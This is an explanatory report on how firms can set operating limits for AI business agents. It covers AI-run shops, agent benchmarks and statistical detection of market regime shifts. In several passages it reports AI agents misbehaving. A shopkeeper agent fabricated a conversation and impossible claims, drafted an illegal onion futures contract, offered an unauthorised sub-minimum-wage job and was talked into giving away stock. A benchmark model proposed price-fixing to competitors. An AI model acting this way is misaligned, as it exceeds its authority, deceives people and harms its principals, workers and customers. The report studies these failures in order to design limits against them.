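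Sellers also disagree about whether to deal with agents. Amazon blocked purchases by Meta's Muse assistant in September, and United Airlines has said it will keep personal assistants out of its booking systems, while Walmart plans to let customers authorise agents. A purchasing agent's domain therefore depends partly on permissions that other firms can withdraw suddenly. The principal should decide in advance what the agent does when a listed supplier blocks it, and should forbid it from posing as a person to get round the block.

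### When an allowlist is worth its cost

An allowlist makes the agent miss better offers. If the manufacturer spends €5 million a year and an open search would find prices 1% lower, the list costs it €50,000 a year, not counting the cost of vetting suppliers. The list may also entrench the firms already on it. If only three of the 60 suppliers sell bearings, for example, and they know that the agent can't buy elsewhere, they can raise their prices.

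New firms bear losses that don't appear in the manufacturer's accounts. A rule requiring two years of trading history excludes every younger company, and if most buyers adopt it, a new company can't build up a history at all. Whoever controls a widely used agent could have a similar effect on a whole market. National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?* warns that such a company could determine which financial products consumers see. AP2 argues that closed payment schemes would limit users to certain merchants and raise barriers for small businesses, although its backers have an interest in promoting an open one.

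The manufacturer can reduce these costs by letting the agent collect quotes from anyone but order only from the list. When an outsider offers bearings for 8% less, the agent reports the offer and an employee decides whether to vet the firm. The manufacturer then gets most of the saving, but later. The agent also has to read messages from strangers who may try to manipulate it. The manufacturer could also set aside small trial orders for new suppliers and pay only after inspecting the goods.

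Let V be yearly spending, s the share of it that an open search would save, c the yearly cost of vetting, and B the yearly losses that the allowlist prevents and cheaper limits would not. The list is worth having if

B > sV + c

With vetting costs of €30,000, the manufacturer's list has to prevent more than €80,000 of losses a year, the value of four orders at the agent's cap of €20,000. This seems plausible for bearings, because a counterfeit €40 bearing can ruin a pump and lead to a warranty claim for far more. For packaging, sanctions screening, a few attribute rules and a low exposure limit would probably be enough, because many firms sell it, a bad box does little damage and the agent can pay after delivery.

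## What AI-run shops have shown about business limits

A few agents have already run whole shops, so there is some evidence about which limits a business needs. The best documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. The company doesn't mention an ODD in its write-ups, so readers have to infer the limits from each agent's instructions and tools, and from the times people overruled it.

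### Four deployments

| Business | Model | Starting money | Main tools | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No figure given | Web search, notes, customer chat, price changes | About a month in spring 2025 | Lost money |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | No figure given | The same, plus a web browser, customer records and payment links | Up to December 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
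| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | $100,000 | Company card, phone, internet, staff chat | Since 10 April 2026 | $60,000 left in September |
| Café in Stockholm | Google Gemini | $21,000 | Accounts with wholesalers, job advertisements, phone, staff chat | Since mid-April 2026 | No profit by November |

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had an AI agent run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with a self-checkout, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase of the experiment. The agent was instructed to make a profit and not to order much more than the fridge and storeroom could hold. It could email only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesalers. The agent therefore had a closed list of suppliers, but any Anthropic employee could be a customer.

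Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and two more agents, one to supervise the shopkeeper and one to sell custom clothing. The business also expanded to New York and London.

Andon Labs gave its next agents far more freedom. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying it let the agent "do whatever it wanted" with the space. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona, the company's agent in Stockholm, got a lease, a budget and full authority over operations.

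Neither business has done well. In the spring, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* relayed a Bloomberg report that Andon Market had lost about $13,000. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the rent came out of that money, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 drop, and no limit on the agent's purchases could have prevented that.

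The café took in $5,700 in about its first month and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). But *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fee for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. A cap on the agent's purchases would not cover that fee, so the principal needs a separate cap on the agent's running costs.

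The evidence from these shops is thin. Andon Labs was involved in all four deployments, and its founders told Observer that they wanted to learn what the agent could and could not handle, not to earn a retailer's profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing. In September, Andon Labs also opened a waiting list for Pion, a product meant to run other people's companies. The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists all seven of its early machines in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the field. The failure rate in these shops is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary shops, though a single incident still shows that nothing blocked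 that particular action.

### Limits that held

In phase two, Anthropic gave the agent no means of payment, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. It could still give stock away, but only as much as the machine held. Anthropic also put an agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. The loss was hundreds of dollars, according to Slashdot. The shop's small size limited the damage when the agent's judgement failed.

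At Andon Market, the strongest protection covers the staff. The AI agent, Luna, advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates and hired two people, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the wages. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder.

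It is less clear how much control the people have. The SFGATE reporter wrote that they "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions, and the MLCommons draft doesn't count reflexive approval as supervision. But a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also mistaken an electrical cover fixed to the floor for a loose coaster and asked him several times to pick it up. A fully automated shop would lack the safeguard of his common sense.

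### Missing action limits

In phase one, the agent handed out discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one and gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Its largest loss came from buying a large batch of metal cubes and selling them below cost. A software check could have blocked any price below cost, but the checkout had none.

In phase two, Anthropic's main remedy was a procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time of an item before quoting either. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. The agent could also see what it had paid for each item. Prices rose and quoted delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic.

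The supervising agent, called Seymour Cash, was a weaker remedy. It told the shopkeeper to get approval for every financial decision and to keep a margin of at least 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the supervisor approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. Refunds replaced discounts, much as a trader barred from holding a share can replace it with two options. A weekly cap on the total value of all concessions, whatever their label, would cover both. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite the supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

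A spending cap would not have caught one proposed contract, because no money would have changed hands at signing. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions in January, and Seymour Cash drafted a contract for 400 lb at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself, and the two sides would settle the difference between $0.65 and the January price. If onions reached $1.30 a pound, the shop would owe $260, and it would owe more at higher prices. Onion futures have been illegal in the United States since 1958, and the plan stopped only because another employee knew this.

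When an employee reported shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper offered them a job as a guard at $10 an hour. That is below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone. This offer, like the earlier proposal, required only the chat tool that the agent used to serve customers. A form could have replaced free text for making deals, as with the pump manufacturer's requests for quotes.

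The café set no limit on how much its agent, Mona, could order, and Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, because records of earlier orders drop out of it. A stock limit that counts goods on the shelf and on order would work even after those records had dropped out.

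A list of permitted ingredients would have stopped the AI agent running a Stockholm café from buying anything not on it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the agent's purchases of 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. However, the agent wrote the menu itself, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, so a person would have to approve the list.

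### Conditions nobody had listed

The agents' designers relied on customers being fairly honest, but did not make this an operating condition. In phase two, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted for one name for the supervising agent. The shopkeeper agent believed him, then confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that a human employee was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control.

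Phase two's better results also owe something to the customers. Anthropic notes that its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, which is why it invited the newspaper's reporters to try. Their success suggests that the agent's domain was closer to "an office where the joke has worn off" than to "an office". Such a condition is hard to measure directly. A firm could watch a symptom instead, such as the share of sales below the list price, though by the time this rises the agent has already given something away. (Whether any limit can survive customers who adapt to it is a larger argument, for a later section.)

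Demand is easier to observe. The café served 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week, but by November it rarely made ten sales. Luna had estimated that Andon Market needed about $500 a day to break even. Either business could have had a condition limit that stopped new orders and referred the decision to a person after four weeks of sales below a set level.

A condition can also concern the agent itself. On 31 March 2025 the phase one shopkeeper invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after about a day. Anthropic does not know what set this off, so nobody could write the cause into an ODD. The most a rule could do is pause the agent when it claims to have done something physically impossible.

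### Poor judgement inside the domain

Some of the agents' mistakes did not break any limit that a business would sensibly set. A customer offered the phase one agent $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. The café's agent ordered too much bread on some days and none in time on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Luna bought too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the weekend until its human colleagues talked it through.

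An ODD can't fix these failures, because ordering bread and setting prices are what the agent is there to do. If the firm removes every decision the agent makes badly, the agent may have little left to do.

Ordinary software may do such a job better than most AI models. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a business in which an agent has 20 vending machines, 40,000 yuan and 180 days. A conventional program that sets stock targets from recent sales finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse, similar to the café's mistake with gloves.

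*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run an import-export shop that faced fines for trading without the right approvals. The models' average final worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of runs lost money. The best strategy that human experts designed earned more than twice the best model's average.

### Simulated suppliers who cheat

In Project Vend's first phase, Andon Labs played an honest wholesaler. Simulations can add dishonest ones without costing anyone money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one such test, also by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and some suppliers try to exploit it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum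 price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Real firms generally may not agree on prices with competitors, so proposing such an agreement is another action that needs a limit.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on fraud. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a year. Of its 576 possible suppliers, 152 commit fraud by inflating prices, delivering only 60–70% of an order, or shipping defective goods. The table shows averages over five runs for six of the 18 models.

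| Model | Final assets | Share of purchasing money paid to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

The most profitable model was among the worst at avoiding fraud. It could afford to be, because a cheating supplier in this simulation usually delivers most of the goods or charges a price that an honest one might. A principal who judged the agent by its profit would not notice the problem, and real fraudsters may deliver nothing. The shares also varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. (Fan and colleagues work mostly for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.)

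Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, which the simulation declares after ten consecutive days with an overdrawn bank account. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough money in its sales platform account to cover the overdraft but had not transferred it. A few lines of ordinary code could have made the transfer.

Agents struck 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, and 943 of these involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. Software could compare each delivery with its order and suspend any supplier that delivers less than was ordered. Defective goods are harder to trace because the simulated warehouse mixes deliveries of the same product from different suppliers. A real firm could store each supplier's deliveries separately until it knew which ones customers were returning.

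## How a market regime shift is detected

A business can count its sales and check its deliveries, but it can only infer a change in market behaviour from prices, which also fluctuate when that behaviour hasn't changed. This makes market behaviour the hardest operating condition to check. A detector that reacts to every bad day will keep stopping the agent unnecessarily, while one that waits for near certainty may let it trade for months in a market it was not designed for.

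### Regimes and change points

A market regime is a period in which the statistical behaviour of prices, volumes or demand is roughly stable. In the simplest model, daily returns (percentage changes in price) within a regime are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which traders call volatility. A change point is the moment when μ, σ or both change.

The simplest detector compares the latest observation with a fixed limit, as the share-execution agent does when it checks whether price swings in the past half hour are twice their usual size. Statisticians call this a Shewhart chart. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, point out that the chart loses information because it ignores earlier observations. Ten fairly bad days in a row may be strong evidence of a change even if none of them crosses the limit. Most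 better methods combine evidence from many days.

### Estimating a hidden regime

In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) modelled the regime as a hidden state that switches at random. He applied this model to US economic output and found recurrent shifts between positive and negative growth. He suggested that these shifts could serve as an objective definition of a recession.

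The same method works for share prices. Suppose a market is either calm, with a volatility of 1% a day, or turbulent, with 2%, and the mean return is zero in both. Let p_ij be the probability that regime i today is followed by regime j tomorrow. A calm day follows a calm day with probability 0.99, and a turbulent day follows a turbulent one with probability 0.95. If the software put the probability of turbulence at 5% yesterday, it updates the figure in three steps, which Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, sets out in general form:

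1. It allows for a switch overnight. The probability of turbulence becomes 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.7%.
2. It calculates how likely today's return is in each regime. A fall of 3% has a probability density of 0.0044 in the calm regime and 0.0648 in the turbulent one.
3. It multiplies each regime's probability by its density and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, if ξ_j(t) is the probability of regime j on day t and η_j(t) is the density of that day's return in regime j,

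ξ_j(t) = η_j(t) × Σ_i p_ij ξ_i(t−1) / f(t)

where f(t) is the sum of the numerators for all regimes. After the 3% fall, the probability of turbulence is 47%. If the market falls another 2.5% the next day, it rises to 81%.

The user has to choose the number of regimes and then estimate the volatilities and switching probabilities from past data. These data usually contain few switches, so most applications assume only two or three regimes and fixed switching probabilities, as Hamilton notes. Testing whether there are two regimes or only one is also hard, because the standard test isn't valid when the second regime doesn't exist. If the market enters a third kind of regime, a two-regime model will still assign probabilities only to the two that the user specified.

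### Adding up evidence of a change

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score of the evidence that an old regime has given way to a new one. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of a return x in the old regime and f₁(x) its density in the new one. Each day contributes the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

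which is positive if the return fits the new regime better. The score W then follows the rule

W_n = max( W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n), 0 )

and the software raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative scores to zero matters because years of calm would otherwise build up a large negative total, which a new regime would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

If volatility doubles from 1% to 2% and the mean stays at zero, ℓ(x) = 0.375x² − 0.693, where x is the return in per cent. Returns larger than about 1.36% in either direction raise the score, and smaller ones lower it. The table shows an invented seven-day example with a threshold of 6.9.

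| Day | Return | Contribution ℓ | Score W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5% | −0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.1% | +0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | +1.6% | +0.27 | 1.23 |
| 4 | +0.4% | −0.63 | 0.59 |
| 5 | −2.8% | +2.25 | 2.84 |
| 6 | +2.4% | +1.47 | 4.31 |
| 7 | −3.1% | +2.91 | 7.22 (alarm) |

CUSUM needs no switching probabilities, but the user must specify the distribution of returns before and after the change. The distribution after the change is harder to specify because a firm rarely knows what the next regime will look like.

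### Estimating the time since the last change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid having to specify the new regime exactly. Their algorithm tracks the run length r, the number of days since the last change point, and assigns a probability to every possible value. Each day, every run either grows by one day or ends:

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × π_r × (1 − H)

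P(run ends) ∝ Σ_r P(r) × π_r × H

Here π_r is the probability density of today's return, estimated from the data since the start of that run, and H is the chance of a change on any given day. After a jump in volatility, estimates from long runs fit the new returns badly because they include the old calm data, so probability shifts from long runs to short ones.

With a constant H, the calculated probability that a run has just ended is always H, however extreme the day's return. Evidence of a change appears only when later returns fit a short run better than a long one. The algorithm therefore has a delay too, although it has no alarm threshold. A firm that wants an alarm has to add a rule, such as stopping the agent when the probability of a change in the past 20 days exceeds 90%.

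The user supplies the type of distribution, a rough prior range for its parameters and the typical time between changes. Adams and MacKay tried the method on daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975, assuming that volatility changed about once every 250 trading days. They plotted the run lengths beside events such as the start of the OPEC oil embargo in October 1973. The plot illustrates how the method works, but they did not count false alarms or measure detection delays.

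### Measuring how unusual a day is

The methods so far have followed one series of returns. A fund holds many assets, and sometimes the unusual thing is how they move together. Kritzman and Li (2010), in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, measure this with a formula that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed to compare human skulls. If y is the list of the day's returns, μ the list of their historical means and Σ the table of their historical variances and covariances, the turbulence index is

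d = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

For a single asset, this is the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations. For two assets that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means and have a correlation of ρ, it becomes

d = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two bank shares usually move together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by one standard deviation, d is 1.1. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, d is 10, although neither move would look unusual alone.

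To use the index, the user needs a reliable description of the old regime but not of the new one. For 100 shares, this requires estimating 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. The user also has to choose a cut-off, such as the level that only 5% of past days exceeded.

A high turbulence reading marks an unusual day, not necessarily the start of a new regime. It is still useful because turbulence tends to persist once it begins, and risky assets earn much lower returns while it lasts, according to Alpha Architect's (2020) summary of Kritzman and Li's findings.

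| Method | Result | What the user has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Markov switching | Probability of each regime today | Number of regimes, returns in each, switching probabilities |
| CUSUM | A running score and an alarm | Returns before and after the change, threshold |
| Bayesian online detection | Probabilities for the time since the last change | Type of distribution, prior range for its parameters, typical time between changes |
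| Turbulence index | How unusual one day is | Normal means, variances and covariances, cut-off |

### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Any of these methods can detect a change sooner if the user accepts more false alarms. This trade-off is clearest in CUSUM. After the regime changes, the score takes roughly h/I days to reach the threshold h, where I is the average amount of evidence each day adds to the score.

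Before the change, the score tends to fall back to zero, and only a run of misleading returns can carry it to the threshold h. The chance that misleading data push a likelihood ratio up to e^h is at most e^(−h), so the score has to leave zero roughly e^h times before it reaches the threshold. Raising h therefore increases the time between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only linearly.

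For a small shift in the mean, a short derivation gives more exact figures. Let u(w) be the average number of days until the alarm if the score is now w. In one day the score changes by an average of m, where m is −I before the change and +I after it. The variance of the daily change is 2I in both cases. Since one day passes and the score then continues from its new position,

u(w) ≈ 1 + u(w) + m u′(w) + I u″(w)

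and therefore I u″ + m u′ = −1. The waiting time is zero at the threshold, so u(h) = 0, and resetting negative scores to zero means that u′(0) = 0. Solving the equation for a score that starts at zero gives

mean time to a false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / I

mean delay ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / I

*Robustness of the N-CUSUM Stopping Rule in a Wiener Disorder Problem* (Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis, 2014) gives the same two formulas as exact results for a score that moves continuously. The delay is the average for the worst case, in which the score is at zero when the regime changes.

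### A lost edge takes about a year to detect

Suppose the fund manager also has an agent whose trading strategy has an edge, meaning that it makes money on average. It earns an average of 0.05% a day, with a daily volatility of 1%. One day the edge disappears and the agent begins to lose an average of 0.05% a day, while the volatility stays the same.

The mean has moved by 0.1 standard deviations. Each day adds −0.1x to the score, where x is that day's return in per cent, so a 1% loss adds 0.1 and a 1% gain subtracts 0.1. After the change, the average daily contribution is I = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

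The manager will accept one false alarm in about 1,000 trading days, or roughly four years. The threshold must then satisfy

e^h − h − 1 = 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

which gives h ≈ 2.09. The mean delay is

(2.09 + 0.12 − 1) / 0.005 ≈ 243 trading days

or almost a year. By then the agent has lost an average of about 12% of the money it manages (0.05% × 243, ignoring compounding), when the manager expected it to earn 12%.

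The approximation treats the score as moving smoothly, but the score jumps with each daily return. The error is small here because a typical jump is only 0.1, compared with a threshold of 2.09. It matters more for larger shifts. For a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 5, the formula gives a delay of 8.0 observations, while the software company SigmaXL calculates 10.4.

The detector is slow because the two regimes are so similar: the agent loses money on 48% of days before the change and 52% after it. Xie and colleagues simulate a shift of the same size in their introductory example. A threshold of 2 detects the change after 60 observations, while a threshold of 1 produces a false alarm. By the formula, the average delay for a threshold of 2 is about 227 observations, so detection in their example was much faster than average.

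A more sophisticated method would not help much. When returns are independent and the manager knows their distributions before and after the shift, a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average detection delay for any given rate of false alarms. A manager who doesn't know the new mean will usually wait longer to detect the shift.

### A doubling of volatility takes about eight days

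Now suppose that the mean stays at zero and volatility doubles from 1% to 2%. The average contribution after the change is

I = ½ × (4 − 1 − ln 4) ≈ 0.807

which is about 160 times as much evidence per day. In the old regime, the price moves by more than 2% on about one day in 22, and in the new regime on almost one day in three.

The small-shift formula does not apply to such a large change. A cruder approximation in the survey by Xie and colleagues sets the threshold at the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms and divides it by I. For one false alarm in 1,000 days, the delay is

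ln(1,000) / 0.807 = 6.91 / 0.807 ≈ 8.6 trading days

This threshold is higher than it needs to be. A more accurate calculation, allowing for the fact that a single large return can push the score well past the threshold, lowers the threshold to about 4.3 and gives a delay of seven or eight trading days. With either threshold, the alarm comes within two weeks on average.

The next table shows how the delays change if the manager accepts fewer or more false alarms. It uses the small-shift formula for the lost edge and the cruder approximation for volatility.

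| Average time between false alarms | Delay for the lost edge | Delay for doubled volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 250 trading days (one year) | 108 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 trading days (four years) | 243 days | 9 days |
| 10,000 trading days (40 years) | 605 days | 11 days |

A manager can use a very strict threshold for detecting a change in volatility, since it adds only a few days of delay. Detecting that a strategy has lost its edge takes about five months on average, even with a threshold loose enough to allow one false alarm a year.

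Both calculations assume normally distributed returns, and this assumption matters more for volatility. With a threshold of 6.91, a single return of 4.5% sets off the alarm. If returns were normal with a volatility of 1%, that would happen about once in 600 years. Real share prices jump that much far more often, so the detector would raise more false alarms than planned. The user can replace the normal distribution with one that allows for extreme returns, but detection would then take longer.

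Even if false alarms come 1,000 trading days apart on average, there is roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one in a given year. A firm that watches 50 shares with the same setting will get one about every 20 trading days. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) provides methods for choosing a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm across several tests.

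### Why more frequent prices help with only one of them

The fund manager can detect a change in volatility faster by using intraday prices. Each half-hour return provides as much evidence of a doubling in volatility as a daily return does, provided the software adjusts for the usual rush of trading at the open and close. Because a European stock exchange is open for about 17 half-hours a day, the threshold has to rise to ln(17,000) ≈ 9.7 to keep false alarms to one per 1,000 days. The delay is then about 12 half-hours, or six hours of trading.

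More frequent prices don't help the manager detect the lost edge sooner. If the manager divides the day into 17 parts, the shift in the mean per part is 17 times smaller, while the standard deviation is only √17 times smaller. Each part therefore provides one seventeenth of the day's evidence, and the total for the day is still 0.005. Only more days, or returns with less noise, can help. If the manager could halve the noise by hedging against general market movements, the detection delay would fall from 243 days to about 111.

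A regime shift is easier to detect with the share-execution agent than with the agent that has the trading strategy. Its job is to get good prices for orders that somebody else has chosen, so the manager can compare each execution with the market price when the order arrived. Dozens of orders a day give dozens of observations, though they are not fully independent.

A volatility limit in an operational design domain can detect a regime shift within days or hours. A condition such as "the strategy still makes money on average" is much weaker, because the agent may operate outside it for a year before the returns show it.

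### Recent methods

Newer detectors are mostly designed to handle more data or require fewer assumptions. *High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Graph Spanning Ratio* (2025) applies an online detector to daily prices of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, using windows of 32 trading days. The detector flagged a change in the mean in August 2015, when the Dow Jones index fell by 7.7% in three days, and it flagged changes in variance more often than changes in the mean. This fits the calculations above, since a fall of 2.6% a day is about 26 times the shift in the lost-edge example. A detector can therefore flag the change in the mean during a crash but miss the much smaller change when a strategy stops working.

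*Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* (2026) models Bitcoin's volatility using factors such as trading volume and whether American markets are open. Its detector can distinguish changes in how these factors relate to volatility from changes in the size of the unexplained movements. It found nine regimes in the size of the unexplained movements. The first change in how the factors relate to volatility came in May 2021, the month of a large sell-off in cryptocurrencies.

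An alarm that coincides with a known event is weak evidence that a detector works, because most months have dramatic financial news and an analyst can usually find some near any alarm. An out-of-sample test is better. The analyst fixes the settings in advance, runs the detector on later data, and counts the false alarms and the days of delay. But both counts depend on knowing the true change points, which real market data does not identify.

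*EvoTS-Agent* (2026) uses a language model to detect changes in financial data and tests it on four datasets with known change points. Two are artificial, with changes inserted into the data. A third comes from a public competition in which each series has one labelled break. The fourth joins calm and volatile stretches of real data from different assets or periods, so its price movements are realistic but the sequence never occurred in a real market. A good score shows that a detector can find a clear boundary, but is weaker evidence that it can detect a market deteriorating over several weeks.

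Another approach is to model only normal conditions. *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct normal market data, so a large reconstruction error suggests abnormal conditions. The user doesn't have to define the regimes, and a second program keeps adjusting the error cut-off according to how accurate the price predictions have been. That could be a problem for an operational design domain, because its boundary would move with the cut-off and an auditor would need a record of the cut-off's value each day.

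### Why past regimes look cleaner than live alarms

Charts of market history often show calm and turbulent periods as coloured bands, drawn by analysts who know what happened next. In the Markov-switching example, the probability of turbulence after the first bad day was 47%. Recalculating the first day's figure after the second bad day raises it to 81%. Hamilton calls such revised figures "smoothed" probabilities, but an agent trading on the first day would have had only the 47% figure.

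A chart drawn in hindsight also hides the detection delay. In the seven-day CUSUM example, the alarm came on day 7, but the score was last at zero on day 1, so the best estimate is that the new regime began on day 2. An analyst would mark the change at day 2, and the chart would not show that the agent traded for five more days before anyone knew. Hindsight can hide false alarms too. If volatility jumps for three days and then subsides, a smoothed chart may show one long calm period, although a live detector would have stopped the agent.

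Even a chart without smoothing can use information from the future. If an analyst estimates the volatility of the turbulent regime from 20 years of data, the software's results for year five already reflect any crash that came later. The analyst may also have chosen two regimes because two fitted the whole history well.

A regime model can fit past data well without forecasting much better than a simpler model. *Business-Cycle Analysis With a Markov-Switching Model* (Goodwin, 1993) applied Hamilton's model to eight developed economies and found only marginal improvements over simpler models without regimes. To find out how a detector would have performed live, a firm has to replay history one day at a time, estimating every setting from earlier data alone and using the figures as they stood on each day. The pump manufacturer, for example, would add each steel index figure to the replay on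 the date it was published, not the date its prices refer to.

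## When a regime shift means the agent has left its domain

A regime alarm means that the market has probably changed, but the agent may still be in its domain because it may work just as well in the new regime. An agent can also leave its domain while every market statistic its principal watches looks normal.

| Has the regime shifted? | Has the agent left its domain? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The American housing market froze and then soared during the pandemic, and Zillow's price forecasts failed |
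| Yes | No | Bond markets were in turmoil in August 1998, but a simulated strategy for trading American shares kept making money |
| Not visibly | Yes | Share indices looked ordinary on 7 and 8 August 2007, while funds that traded by computer model lost heavily |
| No | No | A strategy that still has its edge loses money three days in a row, which happens about 11% of the time if it loses on 48% of days |

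None of these firms had written an ODD, so the second column is inferred from what each strategy needed to work. Among other things, the funds of 2007 needed nobody to be selling a large, similar portfolio in a hurry. A fund whose ODD listed only the volatility of share indices would have stayed inside it on both days and still lost the money.

### August 2007

Many quantitative equity funds buy some shares and sell others short in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds suffered record losses. The press reported that they had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

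Funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind on about 3,700 American shares. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. If R_i is yesterday's return on share i, R_m is the average return and N is the number of shares, the weight of share i is

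ω_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

The strategy makes money when yesterday's price movements reverse, and loses money when they continue.

| Date in August 2007 | Strategy without leverage | Strategy with 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
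| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With 8:1 leverage, a fund holds $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for every $1 of capital. Khandani and Lo chose this level because the strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, and a manager would have needed about that much leverage to match the 1998 return. Without leverage, the three-day loss was 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on 2006 returns.

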